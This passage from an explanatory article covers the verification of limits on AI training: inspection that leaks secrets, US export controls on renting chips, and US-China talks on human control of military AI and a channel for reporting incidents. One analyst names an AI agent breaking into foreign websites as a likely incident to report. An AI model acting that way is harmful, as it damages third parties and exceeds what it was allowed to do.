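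The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their account, a state needs enough access to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst if satellites and spies cannot verify compliance from outside and if permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

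Data centres fit that description quite well, because the same chips can do commercial and military work. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also show how quickly the inspected country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, which sites its military uses and how its best laboratory trains models.

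The secrets that inspection reveals can prevent an agreement that both sides want, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the agreement would be worth 8 to each country, and a 60 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. Satellite images and power records give a 20 percent chance and reveal secrets worth 1, records from the chips give 50 percent and reveal secrets worth 4, and inspectors inside the building give 90 percent and reveal secrets worth 12. Only the inspectors deter cheating, but each country would lose more by admitting them than it would gain from the agreement. A device that reported only the amount of training computation might reduce that loss to 6, and the two countries could then agree.

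Daley calls this property filterability. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a hostile government. Better analysis may not help either. If new software for analyzing chip records raised the chance of discovery to 70 percent but also extracted secrets worth 9, the countries would still refuse.

Daley also expects political disputes over the remaining doubt. No inspection system can catch every small hidden run, and opponents of a treaty can present each imaginable evasion as proof that the whole system fails. If the leading country believes its lead will become decisive, it may refuse simply because giving its rival early warning would lose that advantage.

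### Chips and rented computing power

Access to chips can be restricted without a treaty because a few companies and governments already control the supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which buyers abroad need a licence. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

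Companies that rent out computing power can act much faster than a chip exporter. They can suspend a customer within hours, which would stop a 100-day training run even on day 90. A ban on deliveries of new chips would not interrupt that run. If the developer had planned to double its chips every six months, the ban would leave it with half the planned number after six months, long after the run had finished.

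Until recently, American export controls mostly did not cover renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

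A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including the controls on exporting model weights.

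The new threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule would therefore not prevent a run that Scher and colleagues want to ban, although the same chips would need more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

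The rule gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence before they face restrictions on future exports. A customer that started a 100-day training run on the day the rule took effect could complete nine tenths of it in that time. A shorter deadline for training than for ordinary services would reduce this problem, but data centres would have to find out which customers were training models.

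The threat of enforcement is weaker once a buyer has received the chips. BIS claims authority over delivered chips if a foreign data centre changes how it uses them, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But it cannot switch them off remotely. It can mainly threaten to withhold the next delivery, which matters to a growing company in Malaysia but much less to one that has all the chips it needs. Chips could carry a device that required regular permission to keep working, but owners of existing chips could refuse to install software that added this requirement.

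Restricting chip supplies also gives the target country a reason to develop its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to do this. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he was defending export controls and so had a reason to think so. China can also retaliate, since it supplies minerals that American industry needs. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

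A more basic fault is that these controls apply to Chinese companies because of where their headquarters are, so a careful company cannot regain access by improving its safeguards. The controls may slow Chinese AI, but they give no Chinese developer a reason to prefer a safe training run to an unsafe one. BIS also made it harder for companies to trust that compliance would protect them when it claimed that its 2023 rules had already prohibited some of the rentals, which data centres could reasonably have thought lawful. The United States could reward caution by offering chips to companies that accept inspection. Scher and colleagues include a similar offer in their treaty, which could give member countries access to computing power for permitted uses.

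### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit training. At their White House summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

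The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. None of these accounts mentions inspections, limits on computing power or penalties. The agreement on military decisions would be very hard to verify in any case, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it.

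The incident channel could help with detection if it works. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, but Congress has not passed a national requirement. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into foreign websites is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under either standard, a government could stay silent about a dangerous training run that had not yet harmed anyone.

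Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow, because China is near enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks better. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
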